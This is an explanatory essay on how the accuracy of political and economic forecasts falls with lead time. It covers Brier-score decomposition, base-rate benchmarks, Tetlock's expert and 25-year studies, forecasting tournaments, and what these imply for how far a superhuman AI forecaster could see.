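# How forecast accuracy falls with time, and how far ahead a superhuman forecaster could see

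## Lead time, accuracy and chance

Forecasts of political, economic and social events generally get worse the further ahead they reach. Someone who follows a country closely can often tell whether its government will survive the month. The next two years are harder to predict, and for a date twenty years off the same person may be able to say only that governments of that kind rarely last so long. There are two broad explanations for this decline. People may read the evidence badly, in which case a better forecaster would see much further. Or the evidence that exists today may not be enough to predict what happens in twenty years, in which case no forecaster, however intelligent, could do much better. Both are surely true to some degree, but it is an open question how much each contributes and how that changes with lead time.

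How far ahead AI systems could forecast matters for any plan to build a very durable political order on AI. Suppose a state or federation is meant to last for centuries and relies on AI systems far more capable than humans for its planning (an "AI-run order"). If those systems could anticipate wars, secessions and technical upheavals fifty years ahead, the founders could rely on detailed plans and rigid rules. If the systems, like humans, could foresee such events only a few years ahead, the founders would need reserves, ways to correct mistakes, and institutions that still work when forecasts are wrong. The evidence on human affairs covers spans from days to about 25 years, so every claim about longer spans is an extrapolation.

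Lead time is the time between a forecast and the date of the outcome it is about. An accuracy curve plots accuracy against lead time for one forecaster and one kind of question. Terms vary a lot between fields. *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, by the pseudonymous blogger niplav, uses "range" for lead time. *The ecological forecast limit revisited*, by the ecologists Wesselkamp, Albrecht and colleagues (2024), uses "lead time" for the target date itself and says that no consistent terminology exists.

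Ecologists have given the clearest account of when forecasts stop being useful. *The ecological forecast horizon, and examples of its uses and determinants* (Petchey, Pontarp and colleagues, 2015) defines the forecast horizon as the distance at which forecast quality falls below a threshold separating useful forecasts from useless ones. The threshold may be arbitrary (one of the paper's simulations uses a correlation of 0.5 between forecast and truth), set by the people who need the forecast, or based on the performance of a simple statistical model. The last option is the best one for human affairs, because it tests whether the forecaster knows anything that a crude rule does not. The crude rule is to forecast the base rate, which is how often events of the given kind happen, in every case. A forecaster's predictability horizon is then the lead time beyond which the forecaster does no better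 than the base rate.

A horizon reduces a whole accuracy curve to one number, which loses information. Petchey and colleagues point out that accuracy can start high and fall quickly, or start low and fall slowly, and cross the threshold at the same lead time. The curve also depends on which questions are included. People ask different questions about 2050 than about next week, and if the distant ones are easier, accuracy pooled across all questions can stay flat or even improve with lead time. niplav therefore separates comparisons between questions from comparisons of early and late forecasts on the same question, since only the latter hold the difficulty of the subject fixed.

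### Scoring a forecast

*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) introduced the most common measure of accuracy, the Brier score, in weather forecasting. The score for a single forecast is (f − x)², where f is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The average over many forecasts lies between 0 and 1, and lower is better. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% probability scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it does not.

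Because the score squares the gap between forecast and outcome, forecasters do best by stating the probability they believe. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. If an event has probability p and the forecaster states q, the expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The second term is zero only when q equals p. The first term remains even for a forecaster who knows p exactly.

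A bad score can come from several sources, and a standard decomposition separates them. Group the forecasts by stated probability, so that all the 10% forecasts go together, all the 20% forecasts, and so on. Then

Brier score = calibration error + uncertainty − resolution.

- Calibration error is the average squared gap between each stated probability and how often the events in that group happened. It is zero if 10% of the 10% forecasts come true, 20% of the 20% forecasts, and so on up.
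- Uncertainty is b(1 − b), where b is the base rate. It depends only on the questions, and it peaks at 0.25 when half of the events happen.
- Resolution is the average squared gap between the frequency in each group and the overall base rate. It measures skill at giving different probabilities to cases that turn out differently.

A forecaster who always quotes the correct base rate has perfect calibration, no resolution, and a Brier score equal to the uncertainty term, which makes that term a natural benchmark. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) counts a forecast as useful when its resolution exceeds its calibration error, which is the same as beating the base rate. Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification*, finds a related result: a perfect forecaster's probabilities must vary as much as the outcomes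 do. Since every outcome is 0 or 1, this requires both complete confidence and complete accuracy. At long lead times, a well-calibrated forecaster's probabilities move toward the base rate in every case. The variance of those probabilities equals the forecaster's resolution, so the forecasts have little skill when the probabilities are close together.

The main alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score, which is −ln(f) if the event happens and −ln(1 − f) if it does not. The two scores are roughly similar for mild errors but differ for extreme ones. The worst possible Brier score is 1, while someone who gives 0% to an event that then happens gets an infinite logarithmic penalty. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, showed that every strictly proper score splits into terms for calibration and resolution, so the reasoning above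 does not depend on Brier's use of squared error.

Researchers who predict wars or coups often report a third measure, the area under the ROC curve (AUC). It is the chance that the forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen case where the event happened than to one where it did not, with ties counting half. AUC depends only on how the forecaster ranked the cases, so it does not measure calibration. Petchey and colleagues warn that readers tend to overrate AUC figures, because uninformed guessing scores 0.5.

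### Three meanings of "no better than chance"

The phrase "no better than chance" can mean no better than a coin flip, the base rate, or a prediction that nothing changes, which are very different standards. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, a study of nuclear proliferation forecasts by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, the event happened in 5 of 42 cases over 25 years, so the base rate was about 12%.

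Two invented forecasters pick the same ten cases as risky. Four of the five events fall among those ten, so both forecasters have some real information about which cases are risky. The careful one gives each of the ten a 40% chance, and the overconfident one gives each an 80% chance. Both give each of the other 32 cases a 3% chance.

| Forecast | Brier score | Logarithmic score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
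| Always 50% | 0.250 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| Always 12% | 0.105 | 0.365 | 0.50 |
| Always 0% | 0.119 | infinite (0.557 if 0% counts as 1%) | 0.50 |
| Careful: 40% or 3% | 0.080 | 0.266 | 0.82 |
| Overconfident: 80% or 3% | 0.118 | 0.357 | 0.82 |

A forecaster who knows nothing about any particular country can cut the coin's Brier score by 58% by always saying 12%. Estimates of how far ahead people can see will therefore come out much longer when the horizon is measured against the coin than when it is measured against the base rate. niplav, for example, defines the horizon by comparison with random guessing.

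When events are rare, "nothing changes" is a far harder rule to beat than the coin. If the base rate is b, always saying 0% gets a Brier score of b, and always quoting the base rate gets b − b². The difference, b², is tiny when b is small, and in the example it is 0.014. The Brier score therefore barely penalizes a forecaster who rules out every upheaval, which is a serious defect for a planner who worries mainly about rare upheavals. The logarithmic score does penalize such a forecaster.

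The overconfident forecaster has the same insight and AUC as the careful one, but exaggerated probabilities add 0.038 of calibration error and push the Brier score above that of the base rate. This forecaster is past the predictability horizon by the Brier score, but still narrowly short of it by the logarithmic score. Experts who score no better than the base rate may therefore still know something and express it badly, an error that is comparatively easy to correct by adjusting the numbers afterwards.

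The 12% base rate comes from the outcomes themselves, and Tetlock and colleagues note that no observer could have known it when making the forecasts. A person who had guessed 5% would have scored 0.110, only slightly worse than with the true rate, but one who had guessed 30% would have scored 0.138, worse than predicting no change. The rate also depends on which cases are included. Adding 158 countries that were never going to build a bomb would lower it to 2.5% and reduce the uncertainty term from 0.105 to 0.024. Everyone's score would then look excellent, although nobody had learned anything. Comparing raw Brier scores from different sets of questions is therefore close to meaningless, and any comparison has to account for each set's base rate.

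### Events by a date and values at a date

Lead time also changes the base rate itself, and how it does so depends on the form of the question.

When a question is about whether something will happen by year T, the risk accumulates over the interval. If the chance is f in each year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one occurrence in T years is 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ. With f at 1%, that is about 5% over 5 years, 22% over 25 years and 63% over a century. The uncertainty term rises from 0.047 at 5 years to 0.173 at 25, peaks at 0.25 at about 69 years, when the event is as likely as not, and falls back to 0.047 at 300 years, when the event is 95% likely. The Brier score of a forecaster with no insight beyond the base rate would therefore nearly quadruple between 5 and 25 years and return to its 5-year level by year 300, without any change in skill. Petchey and colleagues cite a similar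 pattern in ecology, where the certainty of extinction forecasts is high for the near future, low in a middle period and high again in the distant future.

Other questions are about a value in year T, such as the growth rate, the population or which party is in office, and here nothing accumulates. If the quantity keeps returning to a long-run average, that average is the naive forecast for every distant year, and its expected error is the same at all lead times. *How far can we forecast?* (Breitung and Knüppel, 2018) defines the maximum forecast horizon for such a series as the last lead time at which the expected squared error is still smaller than the variance of the series. In its simplest example, each value keeps a fixed fraction α of the previous deviation from the average and adds a fresh shock. The best forecast h steps ahead keeps αʰ of today's deviation and explains a share α²ʰ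 of the variance. With α at 0.8 per year, that share is 64% after one year, 11% after five and about 1% after ten. Because the share never reaches zero, the horizon in a case like this is the point where the remaining skill is too small to detect or use, and a larger sample of forecasts would move that point further out.

Many quantities, such as population and the price level, drift and never return to an average. Breitung and Knüppel recommend "no change" as the naive forecast for these. Its error keeps growing with lead time, so a forecaster's error can also grow with each further decade and still be smaller than the naive forecast's.

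### Irreducible error

All of these benchmarks set a minimum standard by comparing a forecaster with a rule that takes no insight. The question about superhuman forecasters (hypothetical AI systems clearly more accurate than the best human teams given the same questions) also needs an upper limit on accuracy. Petchey and colleagues use a distinction from earlier ecological work between realised predictability, which a particular model achieves, and intrinsic predictability, which the best possible model of the system would achieve. For human affairs, the limit should also account for what information is available. Irreducible error is the error that would remain for the best possible forecaster given everything obtainable when the forecast is made. Information matters because even a fully deterministic system, which is perfectly predictable in principle, can be chaotic, and then tiny gaps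 in the measurements soon ruin the forecast.

Here p is the probability that the best possible forecaster would give to a case, and f is the probability given by any other forecaster with the same information or less. The other forecaster's expected Brier score is the average of p(1 − p) plus the average of (f − p)². The first average is irreducible, so a superhuman forecaster could remove only the second, which measures how far the other forecaster falls short of the best possible one.

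Nobody observes p, because history happens only once. The careful forecaster in the example scored 0.080, which is compatible with a world where a much better forecaster would score 0.02 and with one where the best achievable score is 0.079. Tetlock and colleagues make this point with nuclear war. The record from 1997 to 2022 would look the same whether the annual risk was 5%, in which case the world was lucky to escape, or a billion times smaller.

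Where scientists have a good model, they can estimate the limit by simulation. Wesselkamp and colleagues used a population model to forecast its own simulated output. The model was therefore correct by construction, and the only sources of error were chance variation and slightly inexact starting values. Its forecasts beat the long-run average for a mean of 16 generations, but the advantage was gone after about 6 generations in a quarter of the runs and lasted beyond 20 in another quarter. So even a perfect forecaster's horizon would vary with chance, and a single figure for it is an average. The method assumes that the model behaves like the world, and no one has a model of politics that would justify that assumption.

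As lead time grows, the information obtainable today becomes less relevant to the outcome. The best possible forecaster's p then moves toward the base rate in every case, and irreducible error rises toward the uncertainty term. The lead time at which irreducible error reaches that term is the best possible forecaster's predictability horizon. Greater intelligence does not extend this horizon, but better information can, since what is obtainable depends on the instruments and records of the day. Weather forecasters have extended their own horizon over the past decades, which Petchey and colleagues attribute to more computing power and better methods, including better ways of feeding observations into the models.

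## Expert forecasts over five to twenty-five years

### *Expert Political Judgment*

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the first large test of how well experts forecast world affairs and reported it in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. According to *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019), the idea came from Cold War discussions in which renowned experts authoritatively contradicted one another and ignored all counterarguments. Tetlock then spent 20 years collecting forecasts from 284 people, including economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists, who averaged more than 12 years' experience in their specialties.

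A typical question offered three answers. Collins, in *Expert Political Judgment*, gives the example of whether GDP growth would be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. The expert rated the likelihood of each answer from 0 to 10, with the ratings adding up to 10. Each prediction would therefore usually contain three probability estimates, which explains why published counts of the forecasts differ so much. *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* gives 82,361 probability estimates, while *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) gives about 29,000 predictions.

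In 2019, Luke Muehlhauser reviewed the evidence on long-range forecasting for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking foundation, and his notes describe the design of Tetlock's study in more detail. Each expert answered questions about two countries inside their specialty and two outside it, so Tetlock could compare specialists with educated outsiders. The most common lead times were 1, 3, 5, 10 and 25 years. When Tetlock's book came out, only a few of the 10-year questions and none of the 25-year ones had come due, so its "short-term" results cover one to two years and its "long-term" results mostly cover three to five.

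The book is best known for comparing experts with a dart-throwing chimp, meaning a forecaster who gives every possible answer the same probability. *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) summarizes the results. The average expert was slightly more accurate than the chimp and slightly less accurate than a simple rule that always predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models were the most accurate. Specialists struggled to do better than outsiders, and Gardner and Tetlock think that extra knowledge stops improving accuracy at about the level of an attentive reader of *The Economist*.

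Overconfidence accounts for some of this. A review of Tetlock and Gardner's later book *Superforecasting* reports that about 15% of the events that experts gave little or no chance happened anyway, and about 27% of the events they called sure things did not happen. The average also combines two styles of thinking that performed differently. Experts whom Tetlock called hedgehogs applied one favourite idea to everything, often described outcomes as certain or impossible, and did clearly worse than even the chimp. Those he called foxes used many sources and doubted themselves more. They beat the chimp and sometimes beat extrapolation, though not by much. The two groups did not differ in qualifications, ideology or access to classified information.

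Foxes, the experts who drew on many ideas, forecast better than hedgehogs, who relied on one big idea, and statistical models did better than both. A fair part of the average expert's error therefore probably came from poor judgment rather than from the unpredictability of events, though how large a part is unknown.

### The claim that experts fall to chance in five years

Many people have drawn the stronger conclusion from the book that experts do no better than chance about five years ahead. Some of the exaggeration came from reviewers. Louis Menand, quoted in the World Bank's *(Not) predicting the future*, called people who study the world for a living "poorer forecasters than dart-throwing monkeys", although the average expert in the study did slightly better than chance.

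But Tetlock's own public statements were not much milder. In 2012 he and Michael Horowitz wrote in *Foreign Policy* that forecasting five years ahead is so hard that "most experts perform only marginally better than dart-throwing chimps" (quoted in The Monkey Cage's *Improving Intelligence Forecasting*, 2012). In a passage from *Superforecasting* that Muehlhauser quotes, Tetlock writes that expert accuracy "declined toward chance five years out" and that there is no evidence that anyone can predict geopolitical or economic events ten years ahead, beyond the obvious and the odd lucky hit. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock said that on five-year questions hardly anyone does appreciably better than the chimp, and that those who do still fail to beat simple extrapolation.

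In their 2024 follow-up, Tetlock and colleagues deny that the book showed that experts were no better than chimps or that forecasting beyond three or five years was futile. On the second point, they write that the book "presented no data bearing directly on that controversy". Tetlock has also told 80,000 Hours that using the book to justify ignoring expert opinion on Brexit was "a somewhat dangerous misreading".

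The record shows only that accuracy was lower at long lead times than at short ones. Muehlhauser looked up the scores and found the drop smaller than he had assumed from hearing about it. The usable data ended at roughly five years, so five years is not a measured predictability horizon. But experts had trouble beating the base rate on leader turnover, policy changes and macroeconomic indicators, so the average expert's horizon for such questions may well be shorter than five years.

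### Why older long-range forecasts teach little

Muehlhauser looked for older forecasts whose dates have passed and concluded that they teach very little. Many are too vague to score, such as a 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, where no one can say what would have counted. Others are precise, but the data needed to check them are missing or contradictory. Forecasters almost never attached probabilities, so readers cannot tell how confident they were. They also had little reason to try hard, since most forecasting exercises had no plan to check the answers.

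Even a precise and successful forecast may show little skill if there is no benchmark to compare it with. A 1980 forecast put world population at 6.35 billion in 2000, up 55% from 1975. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion, so the forecast was close for a 20-year lead time. But it amounts to steady growth of 1.8% a year, and anyone who extended the trend of the time would have predicted a similar figure. Muehlhauser adds that few studies can show which methods caused any difference in accuracy, and that results from one kind of question may not carry over to another.

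Researchers have still scored some large collections of forecasts. Muehlhauser lists several, including Kott and Perconti's 2018 assessment of technology forecasts made 20 to 30 years ahead, and finds that each has many of these flaws. He also commissioned a study from a team whose earlier work had been unusually transparent, which Mullins completed in 2018. The study treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen, which can give odd results. For example, a 1972 forecast in the collection put atmospheric carbon dioxide at 380 parts per million by 2000. The level that year was about 370 and reached 380 about five years later, so the forecast was about 3% off as a level and five years off as a date. Muehlhauser was not convinced by the study's benchmark for random guessing, and he advises against drawing major conclusions from the study.

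### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997, scored in 2022

Tetlock had kept some 25-year forecasts from the original project, and the last of them came due in 2022. He and his colleagues scored two sets. In 1988, 13 people, including four experts on the subject, forecast nuclear proliferation. In 1997, 34 people forecast both proliferation and changes to national borders. Eleven of them counted as proliferation experts and nine as experts on borders and secession, based on how they described their work.

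The proliferation questions asked how likely each country was to declare itself a nuclear power, with at least one verifiable test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. There were 21 candidates in each of the two years. India, Pakistan and North Korea met this standard, and Pakistan and North Korea count twice because they were candidates in both years. The border questions covered 40 possible secessions and boundary changes, of which nine happened, including the secession in Sudan and the boundary change between Russia and Ukraine.

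The table gives the Brier scores. The base-rate forecast uses the true frequency for each lead time.

| Topic and lead time | Cases that changed | Always the base rate | Always "no change" | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Proliferation, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Proliferation, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
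| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Across all lead times, proliferation experts scored 0.034 and non-experts 0.057. Most of the difference came from resolution, which was twice as high for the experts. At 25 years, experts gave an average probability of 72% to cases where a country did declare and 9% to the rest, while non-experts gave 52% and 13%. When experts put a risk above 50%, it was a false alarm 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-experts.

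Expertise made no detectable difference to forecasts about borders, where experts scored 0.097 and non-experts 0.092. Error on borders grew by 0.005 per year of lead time, about 2.5 times as fast as the 0.002 for proliferation. Changes in the base rate do not explain the faster growth, since the base-rate forecast's score rose by about 0.08 between 5 and 25 years on both topics.

On proliferation, no one beat the base rate at 5 years, because only one case in 42 had changed by then, which left almost no room for improvement. At 25 years, the proliferation experts' error was about half that of the base-rate forecast. On borders, both groups beat the base rate by about a third at 5 years, but by only a tenth to a sixth at 25. The average forecaster had therefore not quite reached the predictability horizon on borders by then, although nine events are too few to establish such a small margin.

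The contrast may arise because the causes of proliferation are visible long in advance. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that four questions might reproduce most of the experts' judgments: whether a country has an active weapons program, whether it sees a threat to its existence, whether alliances or treaties could reassure it, and whether sanctions or aid could stop it. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea in 2006. The conditions for a successful secession are less well understood, and its timing may depend more on events that have not yet happened.

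#### Averaging and the arithmetic of risk

Some of the error at 25 years clearly came from the forecasters themselves. Tetlock and colleagues drew random groups of forecasters and combined their answers. With enough people, the combined forecast beat both the average individual and the base rate on each topic at each lead time, and the gain was largest at 25 years. They also tried adjusting the combined forecast for an estimate of how much separate information the forecasters held. This did best at 5 and 10 years, but a plain average was slightly better at 25. They suggest that specialists may have distinct knowledge about the next decade, whereas forecasts for 25 years ahead differ mostly because of random error. Averaging removes that kind of error without any new information about the world.

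Forecasters also raised their probabilities too little for longer periods. Someone who sees a 20% risk over 5 years, and expects the annual risk to stay constant, should give 36% over 10 years and 67% over 25. Most people who gave 10% or more for 5 years gave less than this rule implies for the longer periods. The proliferation experts came closest to it.

#### Other ways history could have gone

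Forecasters can score well by luck, so Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts against hypothetical outcomes. If Iran had acquired nuclear weapons by 2022, the proliferation experts' advantage would have grown slightly. If Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had also acquired them, everyone's scores would have been much worse, but the experts would have kept most of their lead. If Quebec, Scotland or Kurdistan had seceded, the border experts would not have gained an advantage.

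Nuclear war is the exception. In 1997 the proliferation experts put the chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within 25 years at 11%, and non-experts put it at 18%. None were used, so the experts scored better over the 10- and 25-year questions, at 0.01 against 0.06 (lower is better). If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the experts would have scored worse, at 0.85 against 0.73. Their apparent skill on this question depends on a single outcome. At 100 years the two groups gave almost the same answer, 40% and 42%.

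Tetlock and colleagues also extend their curves past the data. They project that proliferation experts would still beat a 50% guess after 100 years, while people forecasting borders would do no better than that guess just after 50 years. These figures deserve little weight because the curves are fitted to only three lead times and the benchmark is only a coin flip. The fitted curve also rises toward a Brier score of 1, whereas a forecaster who simply predicts the correct base rate can expect a score no worse than 0.25.

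#### Weaknesses of the study

Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge the study's weaknesses. The questions were secondary to the main project because few people expected any skill at 25 years. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country. They could answer only in steps of 10 percentage points and were told to round down to zero if a risk seemed closer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of all answers were zero. The rounding distorts the logarithmic scores and hides any ability to tell a 1% risk from a 4% risk.

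The small number of events is a more serious problem than the small number of people. The significance tests treat 126 combinations of country and lead time as separate observations, but the evidence that experts can foresee proliferation depends on only three changes of status, two in South Asia in 1998 and one in North Korea in 2006.

The choice of questions also favoured the forecasters. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately picked slow-moving subjects on which 5% to 25% of cases would change over 25 years, and left out questions such as who would be president of the United States. They concede that whatever predictability they found came from "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". The rushed conditions and the coarse scale presumably put the forecasters at a disadvantage, and no one can say which effect was larger.

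### How sceptics and meliorists read the result

Tetlock and colleagues describe two schools of thought on long-range forecasting. Radical sceptics hold that tiny, undetectable differences can change the course of history, and that no one can tell in advance whether a disturbance will die out or grow. They therefore attribute apparent long-range foresight to luck. Moderate meliorists reply that many social systems correct themselves and stay stable for long periods. They expect some subjects to be predictable for decades and others hardly at all, depending on the period and the forecaster's skill.

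The proliferation result challenges the sceptics' view. The experts beat non-experts even when Tetlock and colleagues counted only the three countries that did declare, and also when they added Iran, Iraq, Syria and Libya. This weakens the objection that the experts' scores were inflated by easy cases such as Sweden or Brazil, which any newspaper reader could have ruled out. The sceptics have a better argument about selection, which is that one favourable topic in one period may be an isolated pocket of predictability, and we can infer little from it about questions that no one chose for being answerable.

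Meliorists have to explain why expertise did not help in forecasting border changes. Proliferation experts did fine under the same rushed conditions, so those conditions are a weak explanation. A better one is that the science is less developed, since political scientists have no account of secession comparable to engineers' knowledge of what a bomb requires. A better theory might therefore pick up signals that today's experts miss, but the results fit equally well with there being few such signals to find.

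Sceptics and meliorists can each explain away almost any result, so Tetlock and colleagues propose that both sides commit to numerical predictions beforehand. In their illustration, a sceptic expects expertise to have no effect beyond five years, give or take 0.1 standard deviations, while a meliorist expects an effect of 0.2, give or take 0.15. The observed effect for proliferation was 0.4, which misses the sceptic's prediction by four times the sceptic's margin and the meliorist's by about 1.3 times the meliorist's margin. For borders the effect was close to zero, as the sceptic would expect. A fair test would need many more topics, with each side nominating questions that it expects the other to get wrong, and its 25-year forecasts would not come due until the 2050s.

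## Forecasting tournaments, from days to a few years

Tetlock's 25-year forecasts came from a few dozen people who spent about a minute on each country. The evidence is much richer for lead times of less than a year. Most of it comes from a tournament that the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency serving US intelligence, ran from 2011 to 2015. According to *Superforecasting*, more than 25,000 forecasters took part and made well over a million predictions.

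### The Good Judgment Project

Five academic teams competed to put accurate probabilities on the kinds of questions intelligence agencies ask their analysts. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock launched with the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won by a wide margin each year. Typical questions were whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date, or whether China's economy would exceed a given growth rate in a given quarter. Most were about events more than a month but less than a year away, according to *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019). A superforecaster told Kokotajlo that the organizers picked questions whose reasonable answers lay between 10% and 90%, which excluded most near-certainties.

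Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, credit the win to five things: spotting talent, training, teamwork, elite teams, and new algorithms for combining forecasts. The forecasters were volunteers who could revise their probabilities until a question closed. The project randomly assigned them to work alone or in teams, and gave a random subset about an hour of training on base rates, cognitive biases and extrapolation. The training cut Brier scores by 6 to 11%. Each year the project named the top 2% of performers "superforecasters" and put them in teams together the next year. For its official entries, the project combined many people's forecasts, gave extra weight to forecasters with good records, and then moved the combined probability further from 50%.

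Some of the top 2% in any year must have been lucky, and lucky forecasters should fall back toward the average the next year. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015) reported that the superforecasters stayed highly accurate two years in a row. According to Kokotajlo, about 70% of them kept their status from one year to the next, and the correlation between all forecasters' scores in successive years was 0.65.

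*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) gives scores for the 1,832 people who made at least 25 forecasts in a tournament year. Together they made 888,328 forecasts on 380 yes-or-no questions. A forecaster who always said 50% would have scored 0.25.

| Group | Mean Brier score | Median Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained people working alone | 0.189 | 0.162 |
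| Trained people in teams | 0.136 | 0.100 |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 0.032 |
| Everyone | 0.153 | 0.121 |

The superforecasters' mean error was about half that of untrained people working alone. Their median error was much lower than their mean, so they were nearly right on a typical question, and a minority of bad misses accounted for much of their total error.

These scores mix all lead times, and the average forecast came only 76 days before its question closed, with a standard deviation of 80 days. Friedman and colleagues say the data provide no evidence about forecasts several years ahead. Across the lead times they had, they tested whether the fine detail in people's probabilities made their forecasts more accurate. Rounding superforecasters' numbers to three levels of confidence more than tripled their error on average, although the median increase was 55%. Rounding increased error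 by broadly similar amounts at short and long lead times, even after they excluded the easiest late forecasts. If forecasts made several months ahead had been little more than vague hunches, rounding should have added very little error.

### How much further the best forecasters saw

The most direct evidence on lead time is a chart from the project's unpublished fourth-year report to IARPA, which Muehlhauser reproduces in his notes for Open Philanthropy. It plots AUC against the number of days left before a question closed, using yes-or-no questions from the second to fourth years of the tournament. He draws four results from it:

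- Just before closing, both ordinary forecasters and superforecasters were almost always right.
- About 375 days before closing, ordinary forecasters did approximately no better than chance.
- At the same distance, superforecasters did substantially better than chance.
- Superforecasters were about as accurate at 375 days as at 125.

Chance on this chart is an AUC of 0.5, the score a forecaster would get by giving the same base rate for every question. Ordinary forecasters fell to chance on these questions after about a year, and so reached their predictability horizon. Other volunteers did much better a year ahead on the same kinds of questions, so the events were still partly predictable and a good part of the ordinary forecasters' error was avoidable. Researchers have since tried to measure how much of the superforecasters' advantage comes from less noise, less bias and better information.

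The size of superforecasters' advantage depends on how it is measured. Kokotajlo quotes Tetlock's claim that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than regular forecasters looking 100 days ahead. In a seminar, Tetlock also said that superforecasters did about as well at 400 days as regular people did at about 80. By these comparisons, superforecasters could look roughly 200 to 320 days further ahead, or three to five times as far, with similar or better accuracy.

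That multiplier depends on the slope of the accuracy curve, so it would be a mistake to apply it to longer spans and conclude, for example, that a five-year horizon could be extended to 15 to 25 years. The superforecasters' curve was nearly flat between 125 and 375 days, so a small advantage in accuracy corresponded to a very large number of days. On a steep curve, the same advantage would correspond to far fewer days.

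The gap in accuracy at a given lead time is easier to interpret. It was close to zero just before questions closed, when everyone could see the answer, and wide a year before. At some longer lead time it must shrink to zero again, because even the best forecaster will only be able to give the base rate. The tournament was too short to show where this happens. Muehlhauser thinks the chart is at least compatible with superforecasters' accuracy falling "fairly slowly" beyond a year, which is a fair but weak reading. The average lead time was 76 days, so forecasts made a year out were rare. Only long-running questions could receive them, so the superforecasters' scores at 375 days and at 125 days come from different mixes of questions. If the long-running questions were easier, accuracy would appear to fall more slowly than it really did.

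### Public platforms and a foundation's own forecasts

Several people have looked for the decline in accuracy in larger, messier collections of forecasts that reach further ahead. niplav analysed data from Metaculus and PredictionBook, two websites used mainly by hobbyists. The Metaculus data contain about 48,000 snapshots of the site's community forecasts on 557 questions, with lead times of up to almost four years. The PredictionBook data contain about 44,000 forecasts by individuals on 13,356 questions, with lead times of up to ten years. Both sets lean heavily toward the near future, with a median lead time of about four months and less than a quarter of the forecasts made more than a year ahead.

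When all forecasts were pooled, lead time made almost no difference to accuracy. For each extra year, the Brier score got worse by about 0.005 on Metaculus and improved by about 0.003 on PredictionBook. niplav also scored each question as a whole and compared questions that stayed open for different lengths of time. Longer questions received slightly better forecasts on PredictionBook, while Metaculus showed no detectable relationship. A 2021 analysis by Dillon, which niplav cites, found the same surprising improvement at long lead times. niplav thinks the cause is probably not that experienced forecasters make more of the distant predictions.

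Within a single question, the pattern reverses, and error rose by about 0.09 per extra month of lead time on Metaculus and 0.07 on PredictionBook. These rates are over a hundred times those in the pooled data and reflect the last weeks or months of many short questions. They cannot be extended very far, because after little more than a year they would push the score past 1, the worst possible. The PredictionBook figure made no sense until niplav dropped questions with fewer than ten forecasts, which left 849 questions. The direction of the effect is believable, but the estimates of its size are very rough.

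niplav tried to estimate horizons from the same data, with little success. For pooled Metaculus forecasts, one plausible curve reaches the accuracy of a coin flip after 3.6 years and another after 75 days. For PredictionBook, the first curve gives 18 years, which is well beyond the longest forecast in the data. An estimate that changes this much with the choice of curve tells us very little about how far people can see.

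Open Philanthropy has also scored its own staff's predictions about grants. Staff give a probability for each prediction, such as whether a charity will hire a certain number of people by a certain date. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, counted 2,850 such predictions, of which staff had scored 743 as true or false. About half of all the predictions were for events no more than two years ahead, and 13% were for events four years or more ahead. The average Brier score was 0.217, and accuracy had no clear relationship with lead time.

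Just over half of the predictions across the whole set came true, so always quoting that base rate would have scored 0.25, the same as answering 50% every time. The staff were well calibrated overall, but their resolution was only 0.037 out of a possible 0.25. Prieto relays a possible explanation from Muehlhauser: people can become well calibrated through reflection and training alone, but resolution takes research on each topic, and staff make most of their forecasts in seconds or minutes.

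The flat curve is much less impressive given the forecasts' low resolution. Staff beat the base rate by only 0.033 on average, so they had little accuracy to lose. A decline would also be hard to detect. If 13% of the scored predictions were long ones, there would be just under 100 of them. Prieto's calibration figures imply that individual scores have a standard deviation of about 0.19, so an average over 100 forecasts is uncertain by nearly 0.04 in either direction. That is more than the average advantage over the base rate, so the data might not show it even if the skill vanished entirely at four years. Staff also scored their own predictions, and 487 that had come due had not yet been scored.

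### Why distant questions can look easier

The main explanation for these flat curves is that people tend to pick questions that seem forecastable when they ask about the distant future. niplav suggests that long-range questions tend to be about topics such as population and climate, which have good models, and short-range ones about elections and markets. Prieto suspects that grant staff avoid writing long-range predictions when the uncertainty looks insurmountable.

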